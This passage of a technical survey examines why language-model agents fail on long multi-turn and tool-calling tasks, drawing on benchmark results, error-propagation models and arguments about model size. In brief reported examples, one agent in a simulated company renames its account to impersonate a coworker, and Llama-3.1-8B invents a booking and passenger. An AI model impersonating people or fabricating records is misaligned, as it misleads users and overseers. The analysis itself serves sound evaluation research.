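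*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the user. It keeps the airline and shop tasks and adds phone-support tasks in which the customer also has tools. For instance, if airplane mode is blocking the customer's mobile data, only the customer can switch it off, so the agent has to find the cause and give the right instructions. A program then checks the phone's final state, such as whether it has service. In another version of the same tasks, the agent receives a written summary of the problem and controls every tool itself.

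GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone tasks when a customer was involved, and o4-mini solved 42%. Without a customer, their success rates were 18 and 25 percentage points higher. Success fell in both versions as tasks needed more actions, so length was a problem even without a conversation. The difference between the two versions also shrank on the longest tasks, at least partly because success with a customer was already close to zero beyond seven actions and could not fall much further.

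Larger models didn't always do better on tasks that involved talking with a customer. GPT-4.1-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4.1, solved about half of the phone tasks, while GPT-4.1 solved 34%.

### Scores for current models

In 2024, Yao and colleagues left models with 7 and 13 billion parameters out of their tests because the tasks were too hard for them. GPT-4o scored highest, with 61% on shop tasks and 35% on airline tasks. Some much smaller models now score higher on τ²-bench than GPT-4o did in those tests. The Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters scores about 80%, and larger versions, up to 122 billion, score barely higher.

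Google's Gemma 4 models continue to improve with size over a wider range. The averages below come from Google's model card on Hugging Face and an earlier version by Google DeepMind. The shop scores come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*.

| Model | τ²-bench average | Shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 29.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 69.0% | – |
| Gemma 4 26B (3.8 billion active) | 68.2% | 85.5% |
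| Gemma 4 31B | 76.9% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B (older, without thinking) | 16.2% | 6.6% |

The 26- and 31-billion-parameter models nearly tie on shop tasks, but their average scores across shop, airline and phone tasks differ by 9 points. If that average gives the three domains equal weight, the gap on airline and phone tasks must average about 13 points.

Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters scores slightly higher than Gemma 4 with 31 billion. Qwen tested its models on a corrected version of the airline tasks, so a difference of 3 points between the families means little. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model could not match Gemma's largest if conversations required tens of billions of parameters.

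OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, runs the airline tasks under one fixed set-up. In the December 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline*, GPT-5.1 leads 141 models with 80.0%, 83 others score at least 70%, and the lowest score is 12.0%. Weak models get some of their points for doing nothing, because when a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, a run can pass as long as the database stays unchanged. An agent that transferred every caller to a human would also pass such a task. This makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

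In one of OpenRouter's examples, a customer asked Llama-3.1-8B to remove a passenger from a booking, which the policy doesn't allow. The model first tried to change a booking under a number the customer had never given, for an invented passenger called John Doe. After finding the real booking, it sent a call that the tool rejected and then repeated it four times. The calls fitted the tool's schema, so they would have passed a test that checked only their format. On another task, GPT-4o-mini similarly repeated a rejected payment until it reached the limit of 200 steps.

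### Errors by the simulated user

Barres and colleagues had people check conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. The simulated user made at least one mistake in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of phone conversations. Mistakes that made success impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. The researchers attribute the lower rates on phone tasks to the simulated user's tools, which limit what it can do and report.

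If 13% of airline conversations cannot succeed, even a perfect agent would score only about 87%. The user's mistakes can also make scores fall as conversations get longer, even if the agent does nothing wrong. Suppose each user message has a 2% chance of ruining the task. A perfect agent would then fail 8% of conversations with four user messages and 22% of those with twelve. An agent that asks unnecessary questions gives the user more chances to make a mistake, so the user may cause some of a weak model's failures.

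OpenRouter simulates the user with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes ends the conversation early or reveals its hidden instructions. Changing the simulator shifts every score, so a comparison between a small and a large model is fair only if both use the same simulator.

### One request in several pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user gives the details of a request gradually. They split 600 complete requests into pieces. In one request, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

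The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including tool calls from the Berkeley leaderboard. When a request was split across several messages, models scored 39% lower on average than when they received it all at once. Scores fell only about 5% when the pieces were listed in a single message, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

The table gives each model's average loss over all the tasks, followed by its results on tool calls alone.

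| Model | Parameters | Average loss | Tool calls, whole request | Tool calls, in pieces | Loss on tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 37.5% | 82.9 | 45.5 | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 49.5% | 56.1 | 13.8 | 75% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 38.3% | 82.7 | 34.1 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 35.8% | 95.0 | 71.0 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 33.9% | 98.0 | 69.9 | 29% |
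| Command A | 111 billion | 39.6% | 98.5 | 72.0 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 39.2% | 97.0 | 47.5 | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | unpublished | 47.6% | 83.5 | 55.9 | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | unpublished | 34.1% | 95.4 | 33.3 | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | unpublished | 43.8% | 94.1 | 52.4 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 42.1% | 96.1 | 65.0 | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | unpublished | 38.2% | 94.7 | 62.9 | 34% |
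| o3 | unpublished | 35.9% | 89.8 | 60.2 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | unpublished | 34.2% | 88.4 | 42.6 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unpublished | 35.5% | 97.8 | 36.3 | 63% |

The average loss hardly varies with size. Llama with 8 billion parameters lost 37.5%, and DeepSeek-R1, more than eighty times as large, lost 39.2%. Among the small models, only OLMo 2 is an exception. If every model loses the same share of its successes in a conversation, conversation doesn't put small models at a greater disadvantage, and the gap in percentage points between small and large models shrinks.

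However, the losses varied between tasks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost almost nothing on captions for tables because it scored only 13.7 to begin with, and this lowers its average loss. On tool calls, the three smallest open models lost 45% to 75%, while three of the four larger ones lost less than 30%. The gap between the two Llama models grew from 12 to 25 points.

Even this does not clearly show that small models suffer an extra penalty. If the conversation had only given both Llama models more chances to err, the ratio between the logarithms of their success rates would have stayed the same. Instead, it fell from 3.7 to 2.3. Two of the strongest models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each lost more than 60% on tool calls, which was more than the Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost.

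Laban and colleagues also measured best-case ability separately from unreliability. They ran each request ten times in each setting, using the 90th percentile score as the best case and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles as unreliability. Best-case scores were 16% lower in conversations than with complete requests, and unreliability was 112% higher. Stronger models were more reliable when they received complete requests, but all models were similarly unreliable in conversations.

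That split depends partly on how the measures work. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail. On those, a model that drops from ten successes in ten runs to five still has a best-case score of 100, so its entire loss counts as unreliability. Even so, most of the requests remained within the models' abilities, since the models still succeeded at them in some runs.

Laban and colleagues split 31 requests into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini over successive turns. Both models became much less reliable with just two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. If errors had accumulated from turn to turn, reliability should have declined more steadily.

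*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares more sizes within each model family, although it involves no tools. The researchers offered models the possible answers to medical questions one at a time and checked whether they kept the right one. Size had no consistent effect across the families. On US medical licensing questions, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's final accuracy was 22 points lower than when it saw all the options at once, while the 4-billion-parameter model's was 7 points higher. In Qwen2.5, the 72-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy than the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. The 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models all ended at about 6%, roughly the chance of calling four coin tosses in a row correctly, so a problem with the prompts may have distorted those results.

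### Misunderstanding rather than inability

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models in these tests can do the task but misread what the user wants. When details are missing, a model trained to be helpful answers by guessing what a typical user would mean. If the user then adds another detail without objecting, the model may take that as approval of its guess.

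Their remedy puts a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows written guidelines that another model derived from five examples per task. Each example pairs a failed conversation with a complete request that had succeeded.

Liu and colleagues kept the four pass-or-fail tasks but put the pieces into a logical order, whereas Laban and colleagues had allowed a more jumbled one. The models' success still fell sharply. The table gives average success over the four tasks.

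| Model | Whole request | In pieces | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper prints 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with whole requests, but the four task scores average 91.1%.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of each model's loss overall, and 74% to 92% on tool calls. A memory system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 3 points, which suggests forgetting was not the main problem. Some of the mediator's benefit may come from restating the request. When Laban and colleagues had the user repeat every detail in a final message, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o recovered about half their losses.

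Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models cannot solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intent. But in these tests the user has revealed every detail by the end, and the mediator reconstructs the request from that same conversation, so a better assistant could in principle do so without help. They also describe the loss in Laban and colleagues' results as a constant 60% or so, when models actually kept about 60% of their score. Their own results are better evidence that a model's strength alone offers little protection. GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its successes, while GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model, lost 38%.

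### Follow-up requests

Users often ask for something else once they have an answer. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests how agents handle such follow-up requests in 2,620 dialogues that draw on 1,827 tools. Each dialogue begins with a vague request, such as when the next big game is. If the agent asks which game, a simulated user says it is a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October. The user then makes two more requests that build on the agent's answers. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judges how the agent handled each of the three requests separately.

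| Model | Parameters | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | Change from first to last | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | 65.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | −5.7 | 29.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | −10.0 | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 65.2% | 51.5% | 49.0% | −16.2 | 24.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 67.6% | 57.8% | 57.5% | −10.1 | 29.3% |
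| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | −9.3 | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | unpublished | 65.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% | −14.9 | 25.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | unpublished | 67.7% | 63.9% | 62.0% | −5.7 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | unpublished | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | −2.1 | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | unpublished | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | −6.1 | 39.8% |

Among the open-weight models, size doesn't predict how well a model performs or how much it declines. Gemma 4 almost matches GLM-5.2, which has 24 times as many parameters, and the smallest model declines the least. But the comparison mixes model generations, and Qwen3.5 has fewer active parameters than Qwen3.6. ToolTurns also includes no open-weight model below 27 billion parameters, so it can't show whether models with 4 or 8 billion would decline more.

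The decline of gpt-oss is partly due to the format of its answers. In 56% of its dialogues, it answered at least once in ordinary text instead of calling the function that ends a request. The request then stayed open while the user kept talking, and the judge assessed whatever answer came last. In one dialogue, the user asked when a game started, and the judge assessed an answer about food.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most dialogues, 39.8%. It succeeded on 69.6% of single requests, so it would have completed about 34% of dialogues if its results on the three requests were independent. All nine models beat the rate that independence predicts by six to eight points. Success on one request may help with the next, but the same pattern arises when some dialogues are easier than others. The gap between the strongest model, Opus, and the weakest, gpt-oss, is 14.4 points on single requests and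 14.9 on whole dialogues. Independent requests would produce a gap of 17 points on dialogues, so the gap does not grow faster than repetition predicts.

Most of the decline happens at the first follow-up, where the average over the nine models falls by about 8 points. At the second, the average falls by less than 1 point, and two models partly recover. Going from one exchange to several seems to matter more than the number of exchanges, as with the requests that Laban and colleagues split into pieces.

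The judge may exaggerate the decline because it receives only the tool results from the current request. In one dialogue, Gemma 4 correctly reported the contents of a cryptocurrency wallet. When the user asked for a breakdown, a new tool call returned an empty list, and Gemma repeated the earlier figures. The judge classified them as invented. The answer may still have deserved to fail, since Gemma didn't mention that the two results conflicted.

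Gholami and colleagues have not measured how much this affects the scores, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The judge's explanations include an accusation of unsupported content for 7.3% of failed first requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. At the average failure rates, that is about 2% of all first requests and 7% of all follow-ups. If all of the additional accusations were mistaken and had changed the verdict, they would explain about half of the average decline. The other half would need another cause, possibly that the follow-ups are harder.

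GPT-5.4-mini's score declines least over the exchange, but only because it starts so low. It answered 28% of first requests without calling any outside tool and succeeded on 44% of those, compared with about 63% of the first requests where it did call one. It also gave up far more often than Opus. A model that skips tool calls from the start has less room to decline, so a small decline is a strength only if the first score is high.

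The simulated user adds errors of its own. When GPT-4o-mini failed to find the date of the Lakers game, the user made up a date and an opponent, and the rest of the conversation was about the invented game. GPT-4o-mini also gave the user more opportunities to mislead it, because it sent about three messages per dialogue that did not close a request, while Opus sent fewer than one.

### The effect of size in conversations

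Many small models complete fewer conversations than larger models in the same family, as the scores for Gemma 4 and the smallest Qwen3.5 models show. But there is little evidence that the conversation itself hurts small models more than large ones. Laban and colleagues measured large losses at every model size, and the larger losses of small models on tool calls are no greater than we would expect from their lower starting scores.

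The phone tasks of Barres and colleagues would allow a more direct test. Researchers could run several sizes of one model family with and without a customer and compare the results at each number of actions. If adding the customer lowered small models' scores more than large models' scores on tasks of the same length, while scores were still well above zero, that would be evidence that conversations are especially hard for small models.

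## Finding out how errors spread through a sequence

Scores can show that a small model falls behind on long tasks, but finding out why requires logs of the individual runs. A useful log has one entry per call. Each entry records the call's position in the run, the context length at that point, whether the call was right given what came before, whether an earlier error was still uncorrected, and whether the call contributed to the task.

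Such a log can help separate four possible causes. Individual steps may become less accurate as the run goes on, either because a model's own earlier errors lead it to make more or because a long context makes each step harder. A model may also fail to repair its errors or make more calls than the task needs, either of which can lower task success even if late steps are as accurate as early ones.

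### Checking that the error rate rises

Mittal reports that step accuracy fell during longer runs, that the first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and that agents rarely recovered from it. Mittal concludes that the risk of a new error rises during a run.

These findings don't establish that the chance of a new error rises during a run. If the grader compares every step with the correct state of the task, one unrepaired error makes all later steps count as wrong, so average accuracy falls even if the chance of a new error stays constant. The timing of the first error isn't evidence of a rising chance either. If the chance were constant and high enough to cause an error in about 88% of runs, the first error in those runs would come, on average, a third of the way through. A chance that rose during the run would push first errors later.

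A better check, as in Serval's ledger test, is to compare error rates early and late in the same kind of task, using only runs that have had no error so far. If the rate rises among those runs, the cause must be something other than the model's own earlier errors, such as a longer context or harder steps. If accuracy falls only after a first error, self-conditioning becomes a plausible explanation.

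### Errors that lead to more errors

Self-conditioning appears in a log as lower accuracy after an error than after a correct step, at the same position and on the same kind of step. Differences in difficulty between tasks produce the same pattern. The model in the earlier example has 99% step accuracy on half of its tasks and 91% on the other half. Even if its errors had no effect on later steps, its accuracy would be 95.2% after a correct step and 91.8% after an error, because nine out of ten errors would occur in the harder tasks.

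*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites several results that are open to this objection. When GPT-4 edited code in a system called SWE-agent, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Difficult files could explain much of that difference. Another study cited in the paper compared runs with the same model and task. After a call that departed from the usual route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Differences between tasks can't explain that result, but an agent on an unusual route may still be making good calls.

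In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and controlled the share of wrong totals. They then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Because they chose the error rate, a hard run could not cause both the early errors and the late ones.

With a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, but it improved with model size. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell in all the models that answered without thinking, including the largest, and it fell further as the share of errors grew.

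Sinha and colleagues suggest that models tend to continue patterns in their context, and that larger models are better at this. They write in the text of their paper that size does not reduce self-conditioning, but in a figure caption that size increases it. The claim that size increases it is harder to support, because a model whose accuracy starts near 100% can drop further.

Self-conditioning can widen the gap between small and large models even if both are equally sensitive to it. Suppose each additional percentage point of errors in the history raises a model's error rate by half a point. Over a long run, a large model that would otherwise make errors on 1% of steps settles at 2%, and a small model that would otherwise make errors on 5% settles at 10%. The gap in step accuracy doubles from 4 to 8 points because the small model's history contains more errors, which raise its error rate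 further.

Under strict scoring, though, a run has already failed by the time its history contains an error, so self-conditioning can't explain why small models have shorter horizons on the running sum. Self-conditioning does matter for tasks like flight bookings, where an agent can still succeed after an error.

Qwen3 models with thinking showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, and the software removes earlier thinking from the context, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. The models' thinking did not refer to their earlier answers, so they may have ignored the planted errors without recognizing them. The result therefore doesn't show that thinking models can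 find and repair a mistake.

Anyone repeating this experiment has to decide how to score a model that recalculates the sum from the original words. Recalculating after a wrong total gives a correct new total but an incorrect change between the two.

Sinha and colleagues prompted Gemma3 models to reason step by step before each answer, but this did not protect them from earlier errors. The test was harder to control because the models stopped reasoning if their earlier reasoning was missing from the history. Keeping that reasoning and replacing only the answers would have left correct reasoning next to a wrong total, and the model might have reacted to the contradiction. The researchers therefore had to write artificial reasoning to match the planted answers.

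They also told models to check the previous total before each new step and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 models with thinking hardly benefited, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text. But an agent that doesn't know how to do a task will also repeat its mistakes. To distinguish between these causes, a researcher could correct the earlier errors in a logged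 run, let the agent continue, and see whether its next steps improve.

### Longer contexts

A long context produces a different pattern, in which accuracy falls even in runs without any errors so far and, at a given step, is lower in runs where the tools have returned more text. Sinha and colleagues' runs with a clean history show the first of these signs. Model size clearly helped in those runs, and the largest models lost almost no accuracy over 100 turns.

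Shortening the context may not show how much of the decline comes from length. Mittal tried shortening it on the account, variable and string tasks by giving agents the same instructions in three ways. The table shows how much the log-odds of success fell each time the number of instructions doubled.

| Version | What the agent received | Change in log-odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −0.44 |
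| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with a carried-over state and only part of the history | −0.69 |
| Padded | All the instructions in a single turn | −0.40 |

Success was highest with the full history at every length, and compression made the decline significantly steeper. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result when they shortened the history. They gave Gemma3 with 12 billion parameters only the most recent turns of the running-sum task. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model could keep answering correctly.

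Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. In the running sum, a model needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the next word, so removing older turns removes old errors and surplus text without losing anything the model still needs. Mittal's account task requires several balances, some of which may not have changed for many turns. If a balance is missing or wrong in the carried-over state, the agent may no longer have the instructions it needs to reconstruct it. Mia Li's booking would have the same weakness if the shortened history left out her 11:00 limit.

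Mittal's result shows that this way of shortening the history did harm, but it doesn't rule out harm from length. Compression may have made the steps easier by removing text but harder overall by removing information. Sinha and colleagues' sliding window also removed earlier errors along with text. Their experiment with planted errors better separates the effect of those errors from the effect of length.

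The padded version also provides some evidence about self-conditioning. Agents that received every instruction at once had no earlier replies of their own to imitate. Their success started lower than in the natural version but declined about as fast. This suggests that self-conditioning was not the main cause of the decline in Mittal's tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can write intermediate results within a single reply and then build on a wrong one.

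The slopes are useful for comparing the three versions but not for judging whether errors become more frequent as a sequence goes on. Under the constant-accuracy baseline, doubling the number of steps lowers the log-odds by at least 0.69, however accurate the model is. The natural and padded slopes are shallower than this minimum, and the compressed slope is right at it. Pooling is probably the reason, as with Mittal's projected success rates.

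To test the effect of length more cleanly, a researcher could continue a logged run from the same point twice, once with the full history and once with a short summary that a person or program has checked for accuracy and completeness. If the agent does better with the summary, the extra text was hurting it. Repeating the test with a summary the agent wrote itself would show how much it loses by summarizing badly. Running both tests on a small and a large model would show whether the small one has more trouble with long texts, writing summaries, or both.

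An agent can break down without a full context window. Wang and colleagues report that breakdowns in the simulated vending business did not coincide with the window filling up. Length could still harm performance before the window fills, as it did in the running sum.

### Errors that stay in place

An agent can also fail because it never goes back to fix a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, and most of those turns would look harmless if viewed individually.

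Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, using Anthropic's Claude to read each run and fill in a detailed record. The error that caused the failure typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Agents tried to respond to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but never completely removed the error. Often the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the problem.

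Agents do sometimes repair their errors, but the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent fixed its mistake and succeeded. Even in some of the failed runs, agents had repaired an earlier error before a different one caused the failure. There is no measure of how often people would agree with Claude's records, although in the runs where a human had labeled the origin of the error, Claude placed it within one step of that label 59% of the time.

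To measure repair fairly, a log has to include successful runs. Wang and colleagues give a simple model of what to look for. At every step, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond rescue. A clean run picks up an error with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. If c is the chance that a run is clean and x the chance that it is contaminated, then

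$$c_{t+1} = (1-q)\,c_t + r\,x_t$$

$$x_{t+1} = q\,c_t + (1-r-b)\,x_t$$

Every run starts clean, and a task succeeds if the run is clean at the end.

Suppose two models each make a new error on 3% of steps and have a 5% chance per step of turning an outstanding error into a final failure. The first has a 25% chance per step of repairing an outstanding error, and the second has a 5% chance. After one call, 97% of each model's runs have no outstanding error. After two calls, 94.1% of runs have never had an error. The first model has also repaired a quarter of the 3% of runs that went wrong on the first call, so 94.8% of its runs have no outstanding error. The second has repaired a twentieth of them, so its figure is 94.2%.

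| Calls | 25% chance of repair | 5% chance of repair | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 20 | 84% | 66% | 54% |
| 50 | 73% | 44% | 22% |
| 100 | 58% | 23% | 5% |

The two models score the same on single calls but are 35 points apart after a hundred calls, although neither becomes less accurate when the history contains no errors. A single-call test can't reveal such a difference, and neither can strict scoring, which would give both models the figures in the last column. Scoring the same logs both strictly and by final result therefore shows how many of each model's successes depended on repairing earlier errors.

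The repair rate, r, can also be estimated directly. If agents made 200 calls while an error was outstanding, and 50 of those calls repaired it, r is about 25%. In the example, the model with the higher repair rate eventually fixes 83% of its errors, and the other model fixes half.

Wang and colleagues conclude that survival over a long run depends mainly on repair, but this conclusion depends on numbers they chose for illustration. If the weaker repairer halved its rate of new errors to 1.5%, its success rate after a hundred calls would double from 23% to 46% with no improvement in repair. The model also gives every error the same chance of repair, which is unlikely to be accurate. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, agents noticed a tool's explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Estimates of r should therefore separate errors that produce a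 message from those that don't.

Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, compared a small and a large model on errors that do produce a message. They gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems and calculation tools. The smaller model's rate of invalid calls was 31.6%, and the larger model's was 1.7%. The smaller model's accuracy was 43.4% when it made an invalid call and 73.2% when it didn't. The larger model's accuracy was only 0.5 percentage points lower after an invalid call.

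Choi and colleagues infer that the small model can't correct itself after a failed call. This is plausible, but hard problems may cause both invalid calls and wrong answers, in which case the 29.8-point drop would overstate the effect of the invalid calls. The large model's figure is uncertain because, at a rate of 1.7%, a thousand problems would yield only about 17 invalid calls, too few to distinguish a loss of half a point from one of 20 points.

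Invalid calls also have a limited effect on the overall score. If 31.6% is the share of problems with at least one invalid call, the small model solved about 64% of all problems. Removing the invalid calls could then raise its score to at most 73%, and to less than that if some of those problems were harder than the rest. A more convincing comparison would make the tool fail at random on the same problems for both models and measure how often each recovers.

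### Longer routes to the same result

Choi and colleagues also found that the small model used tools more often than the large one but solved fewer problems. In one example, each model had to calculate 3 minus the square root of 4, where the 4 was the square root of 16. The large model made three calls and answered 1. The small model also got 1 from the same calculations, but then went on to check the result. It swapped the numbers in one subtraction and got −1, then dropped a minus sign in an addition and got 5. It gave 5, the most recent result, as its answer.

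The small model generated thinking before each of these calls. Thinking protected Qwen3 models from planted errors in the running sum, but here it did not stop one from relying on a wrong result it had just produced with a tool. Choi and colleagues chose this single case as an illustration, so it can't show how common the problem is.

One model has taken a longer route than another if it made more calls on a task that both completed. Comparing all runs would be misleading, because failure itself makes runs longer. *Beyond Task Success* tested 27 models in the same harness on 191 tasks with documents, spreadsheets, images and other files. The typical model went through about twice as many rounds in failed runs as in successful ones.

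Nine of those models have published sizes that can be compared. Among them, larger models tended to make fewer calls in successful runs, after the researchers adjusted for which tasks each model had solved. The correlation between total parameter count and calls was −0.72, and it stayed between −0.72 and −0.57 when the researchers left out each company's models in turn. The correlation for active parameters was −0.71.

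This is limited evidence about small models, since the nine models range from 309 billion to 2.8 trillion total parameters and come in only six different sizes. With nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.1 to −0.9.

Comparisons between models from the same company support the idea that size matters, but show that other things matter too. On 102 tasks that both MiMo-V2.6-Pro (about a trillion parameters) and its Flash version (309 billion) solved, Pro averaged 28.5 calls and Flash averaged 33.1. Both made about 15 calls that contributed to the result, and most of Flash's additional calls ran successfully but produced nothing new that the task required. Kimi-K3.1-Pro used 9% fewer calls than Kimi-K3 on the tasks they both solved, although the two models are the same size.

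A model that makes fewer calls isn't always more accurate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 14.4 calls and Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 21.6 on the tasks they both solved, yet Haiku solved more of the benchmark's routine tasks, 77.7% against 66.9%.

How much a longer route lowers a model's chance of success depends on how reliable each call is. Suppose the imaginary models with 99% and 95% step accuracy each take 30 calls on a task that needs 20, a detour about as large as Haiku's. Under the constant-accuracy baseline, their success rates change as follows.

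| Step accuracy | 20 calls | 30 calls | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| 95% | 36% | 21% | 14 points |

With ten extra calls, the stronger model loses about 10% of its successes and the weaker one loses about 40%. If only the weaker model makes these extra calls, the gap between their success rates grows from 46 to 60 percentage points.

A researcher who counts the 20 calls that the task requires, instead of the 30 that the weaker model made, will estimate the model's accuracy per step at 92.6%. The ratio between the two models' horizons will then seem to have risen from 5.1 to 7.7, as if long tasks made the weaker model less accurate. Counting the actual calls avoids this error. A step limit can make the extra calls more harmful, since an agent on a long route may run out of steps, as gemma4:26b often did on AgentFloor's planning tasks.

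The calculation assumes that any extra call can ruin the task, which is often too pessimistic. Repeating a flight search does no harm, and a check may uncover an earlier error. The value of a check depends on how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it overturns right ones. If an agent's answers are right 90% of the time and a check corrects half of the wrong ones, the check adds 5 percentage points of accuracy. It also loses 9 points if it overturns 10% of the right answers, but only about 1 point if it overturns 1%. The same instruction to double-check can therefore help a reliable model and hurt an unreliable one. Logging the answer before and after each check will show which is happening.

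## Testing whether model size is the limit

A small model that falls behind on long tasks may be too small for them, or its training, prompts or tools may be unsuitable. If better training, prompts or tools let it catch up with larger models, its size was not the limit on that task.

Larger models could be more reliable because they have spare circuits that duplicate a calculation, have more layers, or handle long inputs better. The main rival explanation is training, since a developer may have trained a small model on too few examples of long tasks.

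| Possible cause | What it predicts | Change that tests it at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Too few redundant circuits | Occasional errors even on short, easy steps | Combine several answers to each step |
| Too few layers | Errors when one reply needs many dependent steps | Let the model think before it answers |
| Poor handling of long inputs | More errors as the prompt or history grows | Offer fewer tools or a shorter history |
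| Unsuitable training | Errors on kinds of task that were missing from training | Train on more or better examples |

Size may still matter even if one of these changes helps a small model, because the same change might help a larger model just as much. A fair test therefore applies the change to both. If the small model doesn't improve, it may still be large enough, because the researchers may have picked the wrong change.

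The gain may also disappear with other tools. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with only 350 million parameters on ToolBench, a large collection of tool tasks. It passed 77.6% of ToolBench's test questions, while ChatGPT passed 26.0% without that training. A language model graded the answers without running the calls, and the comparison models are several years old. Jhandi and colleagues warn that their model may not do as well with other tools.

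### Several answers to the same step

Larger models kept the running sum correct for longer, even though the task requires almost no knowledge. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may contain several circuits that do the same calculation, so that an error in one has less effect on the answer.

They tried to imitate this by having Gemma3 with 12 billion parameters answer each turn several times and keeping the most common answer. They chose the number of answers so that the model wrote about as much text as it would when reasoning step by step. Voting improved the results only slightly. The model was still less reliable than a larger one that answered once, and far less reliable than when it reasoned step by step.

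Voting would have helped a lot if the errors had been independent. Taking the majority of three answers would have raised a model's accuracy from 95% to 99.3% and its horizon from 14 steps to about 95. The actual gain was small, which suggests that the model often repeats the same mistake across answers.

Redundant circuits could still give large models an advantage. The repeated answers all came from the same parameters, whereas the circuits in a large model could differ and so make different errors. A more direct test would disable the redundant circuits in a large model and check whether its error rate rose to that of a small one.

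### Many steps in one reply

A language model produces each piece of text by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes the whole text in parallel, so when each step of a calculation depends on the previous result, the model can complete only a limited number of steps in one pass. Larger models usually have more layers, so they might complete more steps before answering.

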